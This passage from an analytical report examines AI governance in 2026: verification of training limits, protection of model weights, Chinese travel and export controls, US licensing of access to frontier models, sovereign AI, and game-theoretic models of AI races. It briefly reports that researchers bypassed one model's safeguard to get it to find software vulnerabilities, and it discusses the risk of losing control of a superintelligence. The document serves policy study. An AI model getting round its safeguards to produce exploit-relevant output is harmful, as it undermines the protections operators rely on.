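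Verification research also carries risks. Work on chips may require detailed knowledge of a rival's hardware, and a partner could build a secret flaw into the tools that later lets it cheat. Bucknall and colleagues suggest developing the tools in the open and paying people to find flaws. They cite a Cold War precedent, in which American and Soviet scientists jointly tested methods of monitoring nuclear explosions. Their ranking of the four areas is a reasoned judgement, since nobody has measured how much such projects leak, and it does not compare the areas' benefits. Still, it suggests that the incident channel agreed by Washington and Beijing in September 2026 is a sensible place to begin, because the two sides could define incidents without giving each other access to their laboratories.

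### How ready the methods are in 2026

Scher and Thiergart judged in 2024 that the vast majority of the methods they reviewed needed years of research. Progress since then has been mostly designs and small experiments. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) rates 20 hardware methods and finds that the ones a treaty would need most are the least mature.

| Method | State in 2026 | What the inspected state gives away |
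|---|---|---|
| Inspectors and cameras | Usable now | The layout, equipment and security of its data centres |
| Interviews and whistle-blowers | Usable now, with uncertain results | Whatever the person knows |
| Remote location checks | New, and dependent on well-protected keys | The rough location of its chips |
| Current sensors | Tested on single chips | The timing and type of work |
| Traffic gateway | A design, with a demonstration device still to build | Fingerprints of its traffic |
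| Metering built into chips | 18 months to 4 years of development, then about 4 years to spread | Depends on the design |

The methods states could use now tend to be the most intrusive, while the discreet ones are unfinished. Two governments that wanted to limit training in late 2026 would have to let foreign inspectors into their data centres or accept considerable uncertainty. Waiting for better methods is also risky. Ansari warns that hardware controls depend on a few companies making nearly all advanced chips, and that this concentration may not last much longer than it takes to develop the controls.

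*Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) proposes trying verification methods on chip exports first. The United States already wants to know where its chips end up, and checks on foreign buyers would show which methods work before a treaty depended on them. These checks would test the technology well but reveal little about the politics of inspection, because a company that wants American chips has to accept the seller's conditions, while China could demand to inspect American data centres in return.

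## Why states close or nationalise their AI programmes

The third step in the argument is that states close their AI programmes when they cannot rely on agreements, but people use "closing" for three responses. A laboratory can hide its work from thieves and still sell its models worldwide. A government can build sovereign AI, meaning computing, models and data under its own control, and still publish all of it. A government can also put AI development, or the release of new models, under its security agencies' direction, which comes closest to a closed national programme.

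| Response | What prompts it | What the state or company does | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hiding work from thieves | Fear that a rival will copy models or methods, or hire away the staff | Isolates weights, vets staff, restricts travel and exports | Slower research and harder recruitment |
| Building sovereign AI | Fear that a foreign supplier will cut off access or read the data | Pays for domestic data centres and models | Money, and often weaker models |
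| Government direction | Fear of misuse, or a wish to win a race | Funds state projects, tests models in secret, decides who may use them | Less outside scrutiny, and friction with allies |

### Protecting the weights

The best-known security proposals for frontier laboratories are in *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024), by Nevo and colleagues, published by the American research institute RAND. It lists 38 ways to steal a model's weights and describes five levels of protection. The lowest level stops amateurs, and the highest should stop most operations by the most capable states, which might put 1,000 specialists and a billion dollars into a single theft. Nevo and colleagues thought laboratories would probably need help from national security agencies to reach the highest level. They recommend keeping all copies of the weights on a few well-guarded systems and giving far fewer employees access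 to them.

Limiting the speed of outgoing data is one of the simpler defences against theft of model weights, because the files are very large. If a model took up 2 terabytes and the connection let out 10 megabits a second, a thief would need more than 18 days to copy it, and somebody might notice the transfer in that time. Anthropic introduced controls of this kind in May 2025. The Financial Times reported in July 2025 that OpenAI had limited which employees could discuss new projects, moved some technology to offline computers and installed fingerprint scanners. The company had sped up this work after DeepSeek released a rival model that January.

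These measures slow research because engineers cannot correct or build on code they cannot see. But a laboratory that guards its weights can still publish test results, sell access abroad and admit outside testers. Better security might even help an agreement to limit the most capable models, since the limit would have little effect if copies kept leaking to states that had not signed.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the most direct case for nationalising AI because of spying. In *Situational Awareness* (2024), he argued that American laboratories guarded their secrets so badly that they were in effect giving them to China, and that only the state could keep out a determined intelligence service. He expected that by 2027 or 2028 Washington would take charge of a project to build human-level AI.

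The worry about theft was reasonable. In March 2024, US prosecutors charged a Google engineer with copying confidential files about the company's AI chips while secretly working with Chinese companies. The argument for nationalisation is weaker, because a government can vet a private company's staff, guard its sites and warn it of threats without taking it over, as it does with arms manufacturers. Spies can also get into state-run programmes. The US Army ran the Manhattan Project, and Soviet agents still copied its bomb design.

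### China's limits on people and exports

China's government also fears losing its technology, and has focused on the people who can build it. In early 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that officials had advised leading AI entrepreneurs and researchers to avoid visiting the United States. The officials feared that travellers would reveal confidential information, or that Washington would detain an executive as a bargaining chip. By 2026 experts at private companies, including Alibaba and DeepSeek, reportedly needed approval to go abroad. *Beijing further tightens exit-and-entry rules* (2026) attributes the restrictions on senior engineers to fears that Western companies were poaching them. Poaching is legal, and it is a commercial concern as well as a security one.

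In September 2026, Chinese agencies told some founders and executives in AI and chips that their families would also need approval to travel abroad, according to *中, AI·반도체 핵심 인재 통제 강화⋯가족까지 출국 제한* (정, 2026), a Korean summary of a Bloomberg report. China had long restricted travel by university researchers, nuclear scientists and employees of state companies, and it now restricts some people in private business too. An engineer abroad has a strong reason to return if their spouse and children are still in China.

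China's new exit rules for the whole population took effect on 15 September. The authorities can stop people from leaving the country if they suspect them of breaking export or technology-trade rules in ways that may threaten "industrial or technological security". The State Council, China's cabinet, said the rules were meant to safeguard sovereignty, security and development interests, which could cover almost anything. In The New Indian Express' *China imposes travel curbs to protect 'national security'* (2026), Dylan Loh of Nanyang Technological University in Singapore reads the rules as a message that China will act against leaks. Chong Ja Ian of the National University of Singapore warns that the terms are vague and that outsiders will learn what they mean only when China applies them.

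Researchers who cannot travel miss conferences and job offers, and some students abroad may decide not to return. The travel limits could also reduce the number of unofficial meetings between Chinese and American AI experts.

On 16 October 2026 China's commerce ministry proposed export controls on 23 AI technologies, including some that involve models, agents and computing clusters. According to AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026), the draft covers deploying a restricted model overseas, but foreigners could still use it through a website, an app or a programming interface. The ministry would exempt technology that is already public and simplify licensing for open-source exports. It said most AI technology would remain freely exportable and that one aim was to prevent misuse. According to ChinaTalk's *MOFCOM's New Rules and the Future of Chinese AI*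 (2026), exporters of the listed technologies must register in advance until the final list takes effect.

The draft may also be a bargaining tool. In August 2020, while Washington was trying to force the sale of TikTok, China added recommendation algorithms to its export control list, which gave it a veto over the deal. The 2026 draft came about three weeks after one summit with Trump and five weeks before the next. At the time, China wanted looser American controls on chips.

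### What China still publishes

Chinese companies still give away some of their best models, which suggests that China is not simply becoming more secretive. Moonshot published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, after the ministry had proposed its controls, so nobody has to steal them. A month later the model led all open-weight models on an independent index, according to Raschka's *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (2026).

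Scott and Pan's *Allies and partners* (2026), a brief for the American think tank Atlantic Council, describes open-source technology as the centre of Beijing's offer to developing countries, in contrast to American companies' proprietary models. This gives China a reason to keep some of its AI open however much it distrusts Washington, and the exemptions in the draft controls fit that policy.

Some Chinese companies withhold their best models. Bloomberg reported in November 2026 that Alibaba had launched Qwen4-Max, which it said rivalled American models, without releasing the weights. A company can charge for access to a model that good, so withholding the weights is weak evidence of state secrecy. But even published weights do not include the training data or the full method, and outsiders cannot tell from them whether the developer has adapted models for the armed forces.

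### A Manhattan Project in name

The United States has talked about nationalising AI more than it has done it. In 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission called for a Manhattan Project for AI, and proposed long-term contracts and funding for the leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. These companies would stay private and their goal would be public, whereas in the 1940s the government owned the bomb factories and hid their purpose from most of the people who worked there. The commission wanted to win a race rather than to stop spies.

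President Trump also called for an effort "comparable in urgency and ambition to the Manhattan Project" in the executive order that launched the Genesis Mission on 24 November 2025. He told the Department of Energy to combine its supercomputers and the government's scientific data in one platform, train scientific models on it, and build AI agents that test hypotheses and run experiments. The order requires the department, which also maintains the country's nuclear weapons, to vet users and protect sensitive data.

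The Genesis Mission is mostly about science, in fields such as fusion, materials and biotechnology, and the executive order behind it provides for partnerships with companies and universities. In December 2025 the US Department of Energy announced agreements with 24 organisations, including OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. Genesis is a large state project that uses AI, and parts of it are secret, but it is not a state takeover of AI because these companies still own their frontier models and decide how to build them.

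### Who may use the strongest models

Washington has gained more control over who uses frontier models than over who builds them. Anthropic imposed the first restriction itself in April 2026, when it held back Claude Mythos Preview from general release because of the model's hacking ability. Through Project Glasswing, it gave the model to selected organisations so that they could find and repair flaws in their own software. Epoch AI's review of the public evidence, *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), found a real jump in the ability to exploit flaws, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. Anthropic said it was worried about misuse, and under a general release a foreign spy could have misused the model through an ordinary account without stealing anything.

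On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of a newer model. Fable 5 had strong safeguards and was available to everyone, while Mythos 5 had fewer and was for a small number of Glasswing partners. Three days later, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick ordered the company to obtain a licence before giving any foreign person access to either version. The order covered citizens of allied countries and Anthropic's own foreign employees (SiliconANGLE, 2026). Anthropic could not reliably check its users' nationality in real time, so it switched both models off for everyone.

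Lutnick wrote that officials feared the models could reach military intelligence users in China, Russia or other countries of concern, according to a Reuters report in Dawn. But he did not explain why the restrictions were necessary, according to News Times' *Lutnick's letter to Anthropic warned of curbs on top AI models* (2026). The government had acted after learning that Amazon researchers had bypassed one of Fable 5's safeguards and got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities.

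Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) reports that weaker models, including the Chinese model Kimi K2.7, found the same vulnerabilities. If so, cutting off foreigners kept little from China that it did not already have. Anthropic had an interest in reaching that conclusion, but more than 80 cybersecurity executives and experts signed an open letter supporting its position.

The order also relied on an unusually broad reading of the law. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), a law firm's analysis, explains that the department had advised companies in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that using software remotely is not an export. Lutnick cited a military intelligence rule that applies to particular countries, and the firm knew of no precedent for using it against all foreigners. A customer with employees in Canada sued, and House members from both parties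 asked the department for an explanation (Office of Rep. Liccardo, *Letter to Commerce Department on Frontier Model Export Controls*, 2026). In July the official in charge of export controls told Congress that the order had not gone through interagency review and had not needed to (S&P Global, 2026).

Politics is another possible motive, though a feud with one company doesn't fully explain the restrictions. Earlier in the year, Anthropic had refused to let the military use its models for domestic surveillance and fully autonomous weapons, and the government had put the company on a national security blacklist. But *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models* (Sobhan, 2026) reported that the administration also asked OpenAI to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first.

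On 26 June Lutnick let "certain trusted partners" use Mythos 5 again, according to a letter quoted in *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026). American organisations got access first. The government lifted the controls on both models on 30 June, and Anthropic promised the government earlier access to new models, advance copies of threat reports and computing power for testing. By mid-July the administration was deciding which companies could use new models from both laboratories, according to *The White House is now deciding who gets access* (Constantin, 2026). Both laboratories remained privately owned, but the government now had a say in one of their most important commercial decisions.

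### The unpublished framework

On 2 June 2026, ten days before the order to Anthropic, Trump signed an executive order asking AI companies to show the government powerful new models before release. Officials had until 1 August to write a voluntary framework for evaluating the models. Constantin (2026) reported in *The White House says its AI framework is done* that they met the deadline, but that the White House would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it.

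Protect Democracy, a nonprofit, sued for documents on the US government's AI evaluation framework. The government released 132 pages in September, but they revealed very little, according to Marcus (2026) in *Secret US AI evaluation framework has been partly revealed*. It declined to produce the key documents despite an agreement with the nonprofit, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*.

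Some secrecy is easy to defend, because a detailed test of whether a model can break into a power grid might help someone who wants to do so. This reasoning does not apply to the rest of a framework, such as which models need testing, how long the tests take and who decides. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) describes how secrecy favoured the big companies, which had read the rules, while the government had left most open-source developers out of the preview. Groups on both the left and the right asked the White House to publish the framework. *As AI models break free, White House works with firms* (Tucker, 2026) reported in August that members of Congress had already criticised the administration's approach as "ad-hoc".

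Secrecy about tests also means that Chinese officials cannot look up what the US government considers a dangerous model. Two governments that hope to agree on warning signs would first have to tell each other what theirs are.

### Allies ask for access

The June order made allied access to American models a diplomatic problem. At that month's G7 summit in France, leaders discussed a plan to give "trusted partners" broader access, which would help them defend themselves against rivals such as China, according to The Jerusalem Post's *G7 leaders discuss plan to grant access to US AI models*.

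The dispute was still going on when NATO leaders met in Ankara on 7 and 8 July. EU institutions had openly demanded access to Mythos, and at first only a few countries, including Britain, had been able to evaluate it. American agencies were testing the model for cyber defence and digital espionage, so allies were asking for a tool that might also be used to spy on them. In *US control of frontier AI looms over NATO summit*, Stanciuc (2026) expected the official programme to barely mention the subject. Helen Popp, Estonia's cyber ambassador, argued that allies could have every capability their adversaries had if they moved first.

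By then, Washington had begun to relent. Axios' *Trump puts allies on notice* (2026) reported that Anthropic and the administration were continuing with Glasswing, which Anthropic had said would reach 150 more organizations in more than 15 countries. The Commerce Department kept the power to withdraw access. A spokesman for the European Commission said the EU could use OpenAI's GPT-5.5-Cyber in the meantime. Omran Sharaf, an assistant foreign minister of the United Arab Emirates, wanted trusted partners to help write the controls instead of having controls imposed on them.

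In September the White House asked OpenAI and Anthropic to let the US government review new models before Britain's AI Security Institute tested them, even though Britain is one of America's closest intelligence partners. *White House wants US review before UK AI Security Institute tests* (Stan, 2026) quotes the explanation, "Because they're American companies". This explanation concerns which government should go first and does not accuse Britain of leaking or spying.

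Access has also widened in places. *OpenAI gives NATO access to most advanced cybersecurity AI* (Tucker, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave NATO access to the system in November 2026, and that NATO operators used it to build and deploy AI agents during an exercise. American policy towards allies over these months looks more like a series of improvised decisions than a steady restriction of access. Allies may find that almost as worrying, because they cannot plan around it.

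### Sovereign AI as insurance

A government that depends on foreign AI can insure itself by building its own. Suppose, using invented figures, that an ally's loss from a year without American models would be 20 times the yearly expense of maintaining a usable substitute. The substitute is worth having if the ally puts the yearly chance of losing access above one in 20. Before June 2026, a close ally might have put it at one in 50. After Washington cut off every foreigner overnight, one in ten would have been a plausible estimate. The ally could want this insurance even if it were certain that the Americans had never tapped its telephones.

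Scott and Pan wrote in their 1 June brief, before Lutnick's order, that allies worry about a "kill switch" that Washington could use to force a diplomatic agreement. The idea had become less abstract in May 2025, when the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost access to his Microsoft email after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court.

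National strategies have treated dependence on foreign AI as a risk for some time. Canada launched a Sovereign AI Compute Strategy in December 2024, and Britain's AI Opportunities Action Plan of January 2025 said the country should develop AI and not just use what others make. A draft of the European Commission's Apply AI Strategy, which the Financial Times reported in October 2025, warned that states and others could use Europe's dependence on foreign AI infrastructure and software against it. Economic growth is at least as prominent in these plans as security.

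Scott and Pan expect governments worldwide to spend tens of billions of dollars on AI infrastructure over five years. Much of this will duplicate what American companies already sell, and strict rules on where data may be stored make joint projects harder. They noted that in early 2026, government contracts favouring local suppliers over American ones were still more a risk than a reality. A.J. Bhadelia of Cohere, a Canadian AI company, told Axios that governments would work with the American system where they could: "We'll build around what we can't." Cohere sells to such governments, so Bhadelia had an interest in their taking that approach.

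A state can control its own AI without keeping it secret. In September 2025 Swiss public institutions released Apertus, a language model whose weights, training data and methods anyone can inspect. It is under Swiss control and more open than almost any commercial model. France's armed forces, by contrast, have a supercomputer that runs AI on classified data without an internet connection. The French government wanted to process military secrets without relying on foreign services, although the machine comes from a consortium that includes the American company Hewlett Packard Enterprise.

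Fear of spying by an ally has more influence on where governments keep their data. Under the CLOUD Act of 2018, American authorities can demand data from American companies, even data stored abroad. In June 2025 a Microsoft executive told a French Senate inquiry under oath that he could not guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the US government without French approval. Such demands go through a legal process, unlike secret interception, but a French official may care more about who reads the files than about how. This is the clearest way foreign surveillance leads states to pursue sovereign AI, and the result is domestic data centres rather than secret models.

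### Sharing less intelligence with Washington

Some allies seem to have shared less intelligence with the United States since 2025. In October that year, the heads of both Dutch intelligence services told the newspaper de Volkskrant that they had become more careful about what they passed to the Americans, because they were worried about politicised intelligence and human rights. In November, CNN reported that Britain had stopped sharing intelligence on suspected drug boats in the Caribbean because it believed American strikes on the boats were illegal. US Secretary of State Marco Rubio called the story false.

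The Americans have also withheld more. Markos Kounalakis, the publisher of Washington Monthly, writes in the magazine that agencies increasingly mark reports on the war in Ukraine NOFORN, which bars all foreigners from seeing them. Kounalakis describes this as a reaction to the 2023 leak, when an airman posted secret Pentagon papers on gaming servers, including material that pointed to American monitoring of South Korea's government. The exposure of spying on an ally thus led to more secrecy in the country that had done the spying, which wanted to prevent further leaks. Kounalakis also reports that the FBI's director broke a promise to Britain's MI5 to protect the post of an agent in London who was helping to counter Chinese surveillance, and thinks Britain may now be unwilling to believe American officials.

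Europe has begun to build some intelligence capacity of its own. The United States gave it a reason in March 2025 by suspending intelligence sharing with Ukraine for about a week to put pressure on Kyiv over peace talks. On 22 July 2026 the European Commission launched a small intelligence cell, which began work on 1 September. *La guerra sotterranea tra servizi segreti alleati* (Biloslavo, 2026) reports that the cell will follow security developments, coordinate analysis and write assessments for the Commission's president, Ursula von der Leyen. It will therefore use intelligence more than collect it. Biloslavo also describes a fierce dispute over the plan between Rome, Paris and Brussels, which suggests that European governments do not entirely trust one another with this work either.

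The Atlantic Council's *Without allies and partners, the US risks being alienated* (2026) describes a wider trend towards autonomy among American allies. Modern intelligence analysis depends on AI, so a European agency that wants to rely less on American reports will also want to rely less on American models to analyse its own.

### The reasons governments give

Officials' own explanations are imperfect evidence of their motives, but they allow a rough test of what caused each step.

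| Step | Main reason given or reported | Does spying come into it? |
|---|---|---|
| Security at American laboratories | Theft of weights and methods | Yes, by rivals |
| Genesis Mission | Scientific progress and technological leadership | Only as something to guard against |
| Order on Mythos 5 and Fable 5 | Use by Chinese or Russian military intelligence | Yes, by rivals |
| US review before British tests | The companies are American | No |
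| Chinese travel limits | National security, with reported fears of leaks and poaching | Partly, by rivals |
| Chinese draft export controls | Preventing misuse | Not directly |
| European sovereign AI | Dependence, growth and control of data | Partly, through fear of American access to data |
| Less sharing with Washington | Legality, human rights and politicised intelligence | No |

No public official document links spying between allies to a secret AI programme. The nearest precedent is Angela Merkel's proposal for a European communications network after the Snowden disclosures, but it concerned routing traffic, not hiding a technology. There is much stronger evidence that theft by rivals leads states to close or nationalise their programmes, though it explains tight security around model weights and travel limits better than it explains state control.

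The role of failed agreements is harder to judge. American laboratories would have less to fear if they could rely on China's 2015 promise about trade secrets, so its unreliability probably accounts for some of their security spending. But a careful company would guard model weights worth billions of dollars against criminals and competitors even if every government kept its word. None of the governments in the table justified its step by saying that an AI agreement had failed, and few such agreements existed.

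Among allies, distrust seems to be largely a result of restrictions on AI rather than their cause. Washington restricted its models because of China and Russia, which gave friendly governments a new reason to doubt it. They doubted its reliability as a supplier, and would have done so even if no American agency had ever spied on them.

A government might leave an ally's spying out of its documents to avoid a quarrel, so the lack of any mention doesn't prove that such spying had no influence on these decisions. But if spying by allies drove them, a state would shut out the ally it had caught and keep working with the others. Lutnick's order shut out all foreigners, whatever their governments had done. Israel would be a better test, given the disputed reports in June 2026 that it had spied on American officials. Outsiders would need to know which Israeli organisations the Americans then counted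 as trusted partners.

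## How secrecy and theft change a race

A state that keeps its AI programme secret hides both its progress and its methods, but a rival's spies may discover either. A government that learns of a rival's progress can judge how hard it needs to push, while one that steals a method or a copy of the model weights can catch up. These two kinds of information can affect a race in opposite ways.

### A simple race

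*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team gets a random capability *c* between 0 and μ, with every value equally likely. It then chooses a safety effort *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (every precaution). Precautions slow the work, so a team's score is *c* − *s*, and the highest score wins. The winner's AI works with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

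Each team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0, and a rival's success at 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity. With an enmity of 1, a team regards a rival's success as no better than a disaster. When μ is large, teams differ widely in skill and gain comparatively little by skimping on safety.

Suppose there are two teams, both know both capabilities, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety *s*, the rival can win only by cutting its own safety below *s* − Δ. Winning that way is worth about *s* − Δ to the rival, and losing is worth (1 − *e*)*s*. The rival stops trying to undercut the leader when these are equal, which gives the leader's safety effort:

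*s* = Δ/*e*, up to a maximum of 1

Armstrong and colleagues' formula can be applied to theft, although they do not model it themselves. With an enmity of 1 and a lead of 0.6, the leader chooses a safety of 0.6 and the chance of disaster is 40 per cent. If theft halves the lead to 0.3, the leader's safety also falls to 0.3 and the chance of disaster rises to 70 per cent. A leader that was ahead by 2 or more could lose half its lead and still take every precaution.

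If the leader never notices the theft, it keeps its safety at 0.6. The thief, now only 0.3 behind, can then win instead of the leader by setting its own safety just under 0.3, and the chance of disaster is again about 70 per cent.

In this model, a spying scandal could do harm even if the spies took nothing useful. When enmity is 0.6, a lead of 0.6 is enough for full safety. If the scandal raised enmity to 0.8, the leader's safety would fall to 0.75 with the same lead. But nobody has measured how much a spying scandal raises enmity, and governments that already dread each other's victory may not dread it much more after catching a spy.

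### Why knowing more can be dangerous

Armstrong and colleagues compare three situations for any number of teams *n*. The formulas change once μ is large enough that some teams take every precaution.

| What each team knows | Winner's safety effort (at most 1) | Chance of disaster when μ is small | Chance of disaster when μ is large |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody's capability | μ/(*en*) | 1 − μ/(*en*) | 0, if μ ≥ *en* |
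| Only its own capability, *x* | *x*/(*en* − *e* + 1) | 1 − μ*n*/[(*n* + 1)(*en* − *e* + 1)] | (*en* − *e* + 1)ⁿ/[(*n* + 1)μⁿ], if μ ≥ *en* − *e* + 1 |
| Everybody's capability | Δ/*e* | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] | 1 − μ/[*e*(*n* + 1)] + (μ − *e*)ⁿ⁺¹/[*e*(*n* + 1)μⁿ], if μ ≥ *e* |

One of the plotted cases has two teams with an enmity of 1. If μ = 2 and neither team knows even its own capability, both take every precaution and the chance of disaster is 0. If each team knows only its own capability, the chance is 2²/(3 × 2²), or 33 per cent. If each also knows the other's, the chance is 1 − 2/3 + 1/12, or 42 per cent.

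A team that cannot see its rival's progress takes big risks only if it is weak. The winner is then reckless only when both teams are weak, which is fairly unlikely. When the teams can see each other's progress, even a strong leader cuts corners if its rival is close. Secrecy is therefore not always worse, since spies who revealed each side's progress to the other would make this race more dangerous.

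Adding teams raises the chance of disaster in this example. With five teams instead of two, it is 60 per cent if the teams know nothing and 67 per cent in the other two situations. A leak that gives a third or fourth state a serious programme could therefore matter more than one that helps an existing rival. Rendall and colleagues cite a 2020 survey that found 72 research programmes on general AI in 37 countries, although few of those could afford a frontier model.

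### When knowledge makes a race safer

Armstrong and colleagues' finding depends partly on enmity. With an enmity of 0.5 and μ = 1, the chance of disaster is 56 per cent if the two teams know only their own capabilities and 42 per cent if they know both. It also depends on the assumption that the highest score always wins. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races*, drop that assumption and let luck play a part. In their version, a state whose score is higher by *k* wins with probability

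1/(1 + exp(−*mk*))

where *m* is the decisiveness of the race. With a lead of 0.3, the better state wins 57 per cent of the time if *m* is 1, and 95 per cent of the time if *m* is 10.

In a simulation by Emery-Xu and colleagues with an enmity of 0.9, open information is more dangerous than private information when *m* is above about 6, and safer when it is below. At low values of *m*, luck matters a great deal, so a state gains little by cutting corners to stay ahead of a close rival, and seeing the rival does less harm. A weak state that cannot see its rival still cuts corners, and luck sometimes lets it win. The researchers treat espionage that makes secrets impossible as creating open information, so in their model it makes a race safer while the outcome is uncertain and more dangerous once a small lead is likely to settle it.

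They expect decisiveness to rise as a technology matures. In 1939 and 1940, estimates of the uranium-235 needed for a bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it would have a bomb, and by 1944 it was spending 0.4 per cent of its national income on the project.

AI's place on this scale is unclear. Decisiveness is high if more computing power reliably makes AI more capable, but low if the next advance depends on an idea that nobody has had yet. Emery-Xu and colleagues warned in 2023 against hype about language models because experts thought human-level AI was decades away. Progress since then has been much faster than those experts expected, so by the researchers' reasoning the race is probably more decisive now, and knowing about a rival's progress is probably more dangerous.

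In another model, theft can have the opposite effect. According to *Safety Not Guaranteed*, a moderately hostile state that is behind uses a risky technology only if it catches up. Emery-Xu and colleagues summarise the result for bitter enemies differently: a wider gap means more risk. A state that is far behind and terrified of losing may use an unsafe system because it has no other chance, so theft that brought it closer could make it more careful. This is plausible for enemies near war, but seems less so for the United States and China in 2026, which were still holding summits and trading.

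These models also leave out most of what governments could do besides choosing a level of safety. The 2013 and 2023 papers assume that both sides know the same amount about each other, but successful spying usually gives one side knowledge the other lacks. Neither model includes deals between states. In *The IAEA Solution*, a leader can sometimes persuade a laggard to give up one dangerous technology by sharing other discoveries. A laggard that can steal those discoveries has less reason to accept such a deal.

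*Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) examines Dario Amodei's September proposal to slow AI down until safety research catches up. In its model, two firms choose their speed at every moment, and the danger depends on how far the more capable firm has moved beyond what safety research can handle. At intermediate levels of danger, racing and slowing down together are both stable. Faster progress on safety favours slowing down, but never quite rules out a race. Each firm's choice can depend on the other's current capability, so a firm can respond if its rival speeds up, but closed programmes would hide the information it needs to do so.

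Knowing about a rival's progress is dangerous in a race that nobody can stop, but useful if the two sides might agree to slow down.

### Is a race to superintelligence a trust dilemma?

Katzke and Futerman derive their trust dilemma, outlined earlier, from the same premises others use to justify racing. The first state to build superintelligence would gain a decisive military advantage only if AI ability jumped very quickly, since otherwise rivals could keep up. Such a jump would leave engineers little time to learn to control the system, and losing control of something that can defeat the strongest armies would be catastrophic. Even if the engineers succeeded, the few people in charge of the system could use it against their own country's institutions. Katzke and Futerman think a secret, hurried project would make this more likely by leaving no time for political oversight.

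*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that racing states spend less time at each level of AI ability, so safety researchers have less time to study systems at that level before stronger ones arrive. A lead helps only if the leading state is willing to use some of it for safety work.

Spying creates a dilemma for a state that wants to race to build superintelligence, according to Katzke and Futerman. If rivals can steal from the project, they keep pace, but if they cannot, they may attack it before it succeeds. The project would avoid both problems if rivals did not understand what superintelligence could do, but then there would be no race to win. Complete secrecy would also work, but huge data centres and their power supply are hard to hide. Rivals might also hold off from attacking because they expected to win, but the race would then be too close for anyone to slow down for safety.

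This dilemma is slightly oversimplified, because theft is usually partial. A rival that steals enough to stay six months behind may not feel desperate enough to attack, and the leader may still value a six-month lead.

In Katzke and Futerman's illustrative payoffs for the trust dilemma, mutual restraint is worth 10 to each state and mutual racing is worth 1. If only one state races, it gets 2 and the other gets 0. Restraint is then the better choice for a state that sees more than a one-in-nine chance that the other will also show restraint, compared with two-thirds in the earlier table. They conclude that verification could be enough even if it is far from perfect.

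Their paper also gives an example in which a state should race. The United States thinks that if it builds a superintelligence, there is a 10 per cent chance of losing control of it. If it holds back, it sees a 20 per cent chance that China will build one, which it considers as bad as losing control. It therefore builds, even though it thinks China probably would not.

Katzke and Futerman answer that racing carries other dangers too. Suppose the American project had a 15 per cent chance of starting an equally disastrous war, on top of its 10 per cent risk of disaster. The total chance of disaster would be 1 − 0.9 × 0.85, or 23.5 per cent. If the Americans put the risk from a Chinese project at 20 per cent, holding back would be better. But if a spying scandal then raised their estimate to 25 per cent, racing would become the better choice again, so with figures like these a small loss of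 trust could start a race.

The most serious objection concerns what leaders believe about the dangers. Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026), in *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, model two states that can either pause or race, with racing carrying a 15 per cent risk of catastrophe. The outcome depends on how bad each state thinks a catastrophe would be, how far apart the two are, how much the winner gains and how sure they are that superintelligence is possible. A trust dilemma is only one of four results:

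- Both states pause because they fear a catastrophe more than anything they could gain.
- Both race because each fears the other's victory more. This is most likely when they are nearly level.
- Both would pause if they trusted each other.
- The leader pauses, while the laggard sees a chance to overtake it and races.

Theft of AI secrets narrows the gap between the two states, and at any level of trust, a race is most likely when they are evenly matched. Proof that a rival's method works would also reduce doubt about whether superintelligence is possible, and in this model less doubt encourages racing.

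*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence* (Abraham, Kavner and Moon, 2025) reaches a similar conclusion with a simpler model. In the model, states speed up when they think the benefits of being first outweigh the risks, and cooperation becomes more stable when they think the risks are greater. Both states have the same information, so the model cannot show the effects of secrecy.

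Katzke and Futerman assume that states are well-informed, so their argument works better as advice to such states than as a description of 2026. Trump rejected a slowdown in September because the United States was ahead and should stay there. He did not say that he would hold back if he could trust China. Roussel and colleagues think leaders' views may change, since experts and the public increasingly see superintelligence as dangerous. They cite a poll in which 64 per cent of Americans said nobody should develop it until it is demonstrably safe and controllable.

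### Guessing high: the missile gap

Secrecy can also directly lead a state to build more weapons, because its planners have to guess the size of a rival's forces. Suppose that each missile too few is nine times as bad as each missile too many. The planners then do best on average by matching a number that the rival has only a one in ten chance of exceeding. If the rival could have anything from 0 to 200 missiles, with every number equally likely, they build 180, although the rival's expected number is only 100. If better intelligence narrows the range to between 10 and 25, they build 24. These figures are invented, but American planners faced much the same problem around 1960.

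In August 1957 the Soviet Union announced a successful test of an intercontinental ballistic missile (ICBM), and weeks later it launched the first satellite. In February 1959 the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, announced that his country had organised the mass production of ICBMs. A CIA paper that June accepted the claim as fact, according to *Closing the Missile Gap*, a CIA history (Parkinson and Potter, 1975). In early 1960 the American intelligence agencies projected how many ICBM launchers the Soviets would have, and the Air Force dissented with higher figures for later years.

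| Soviet ICBM launchers | Mid-1960 | Mid-1961 | Mid-1962 | Mid-1963 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Actual number | 4 | 4 | 38 | 91 |
| Agencies' projection | 35 | 140–200 | 250–350 | 350–450 |
| Air Force projection | 35 | 185 | 385 | 640 |

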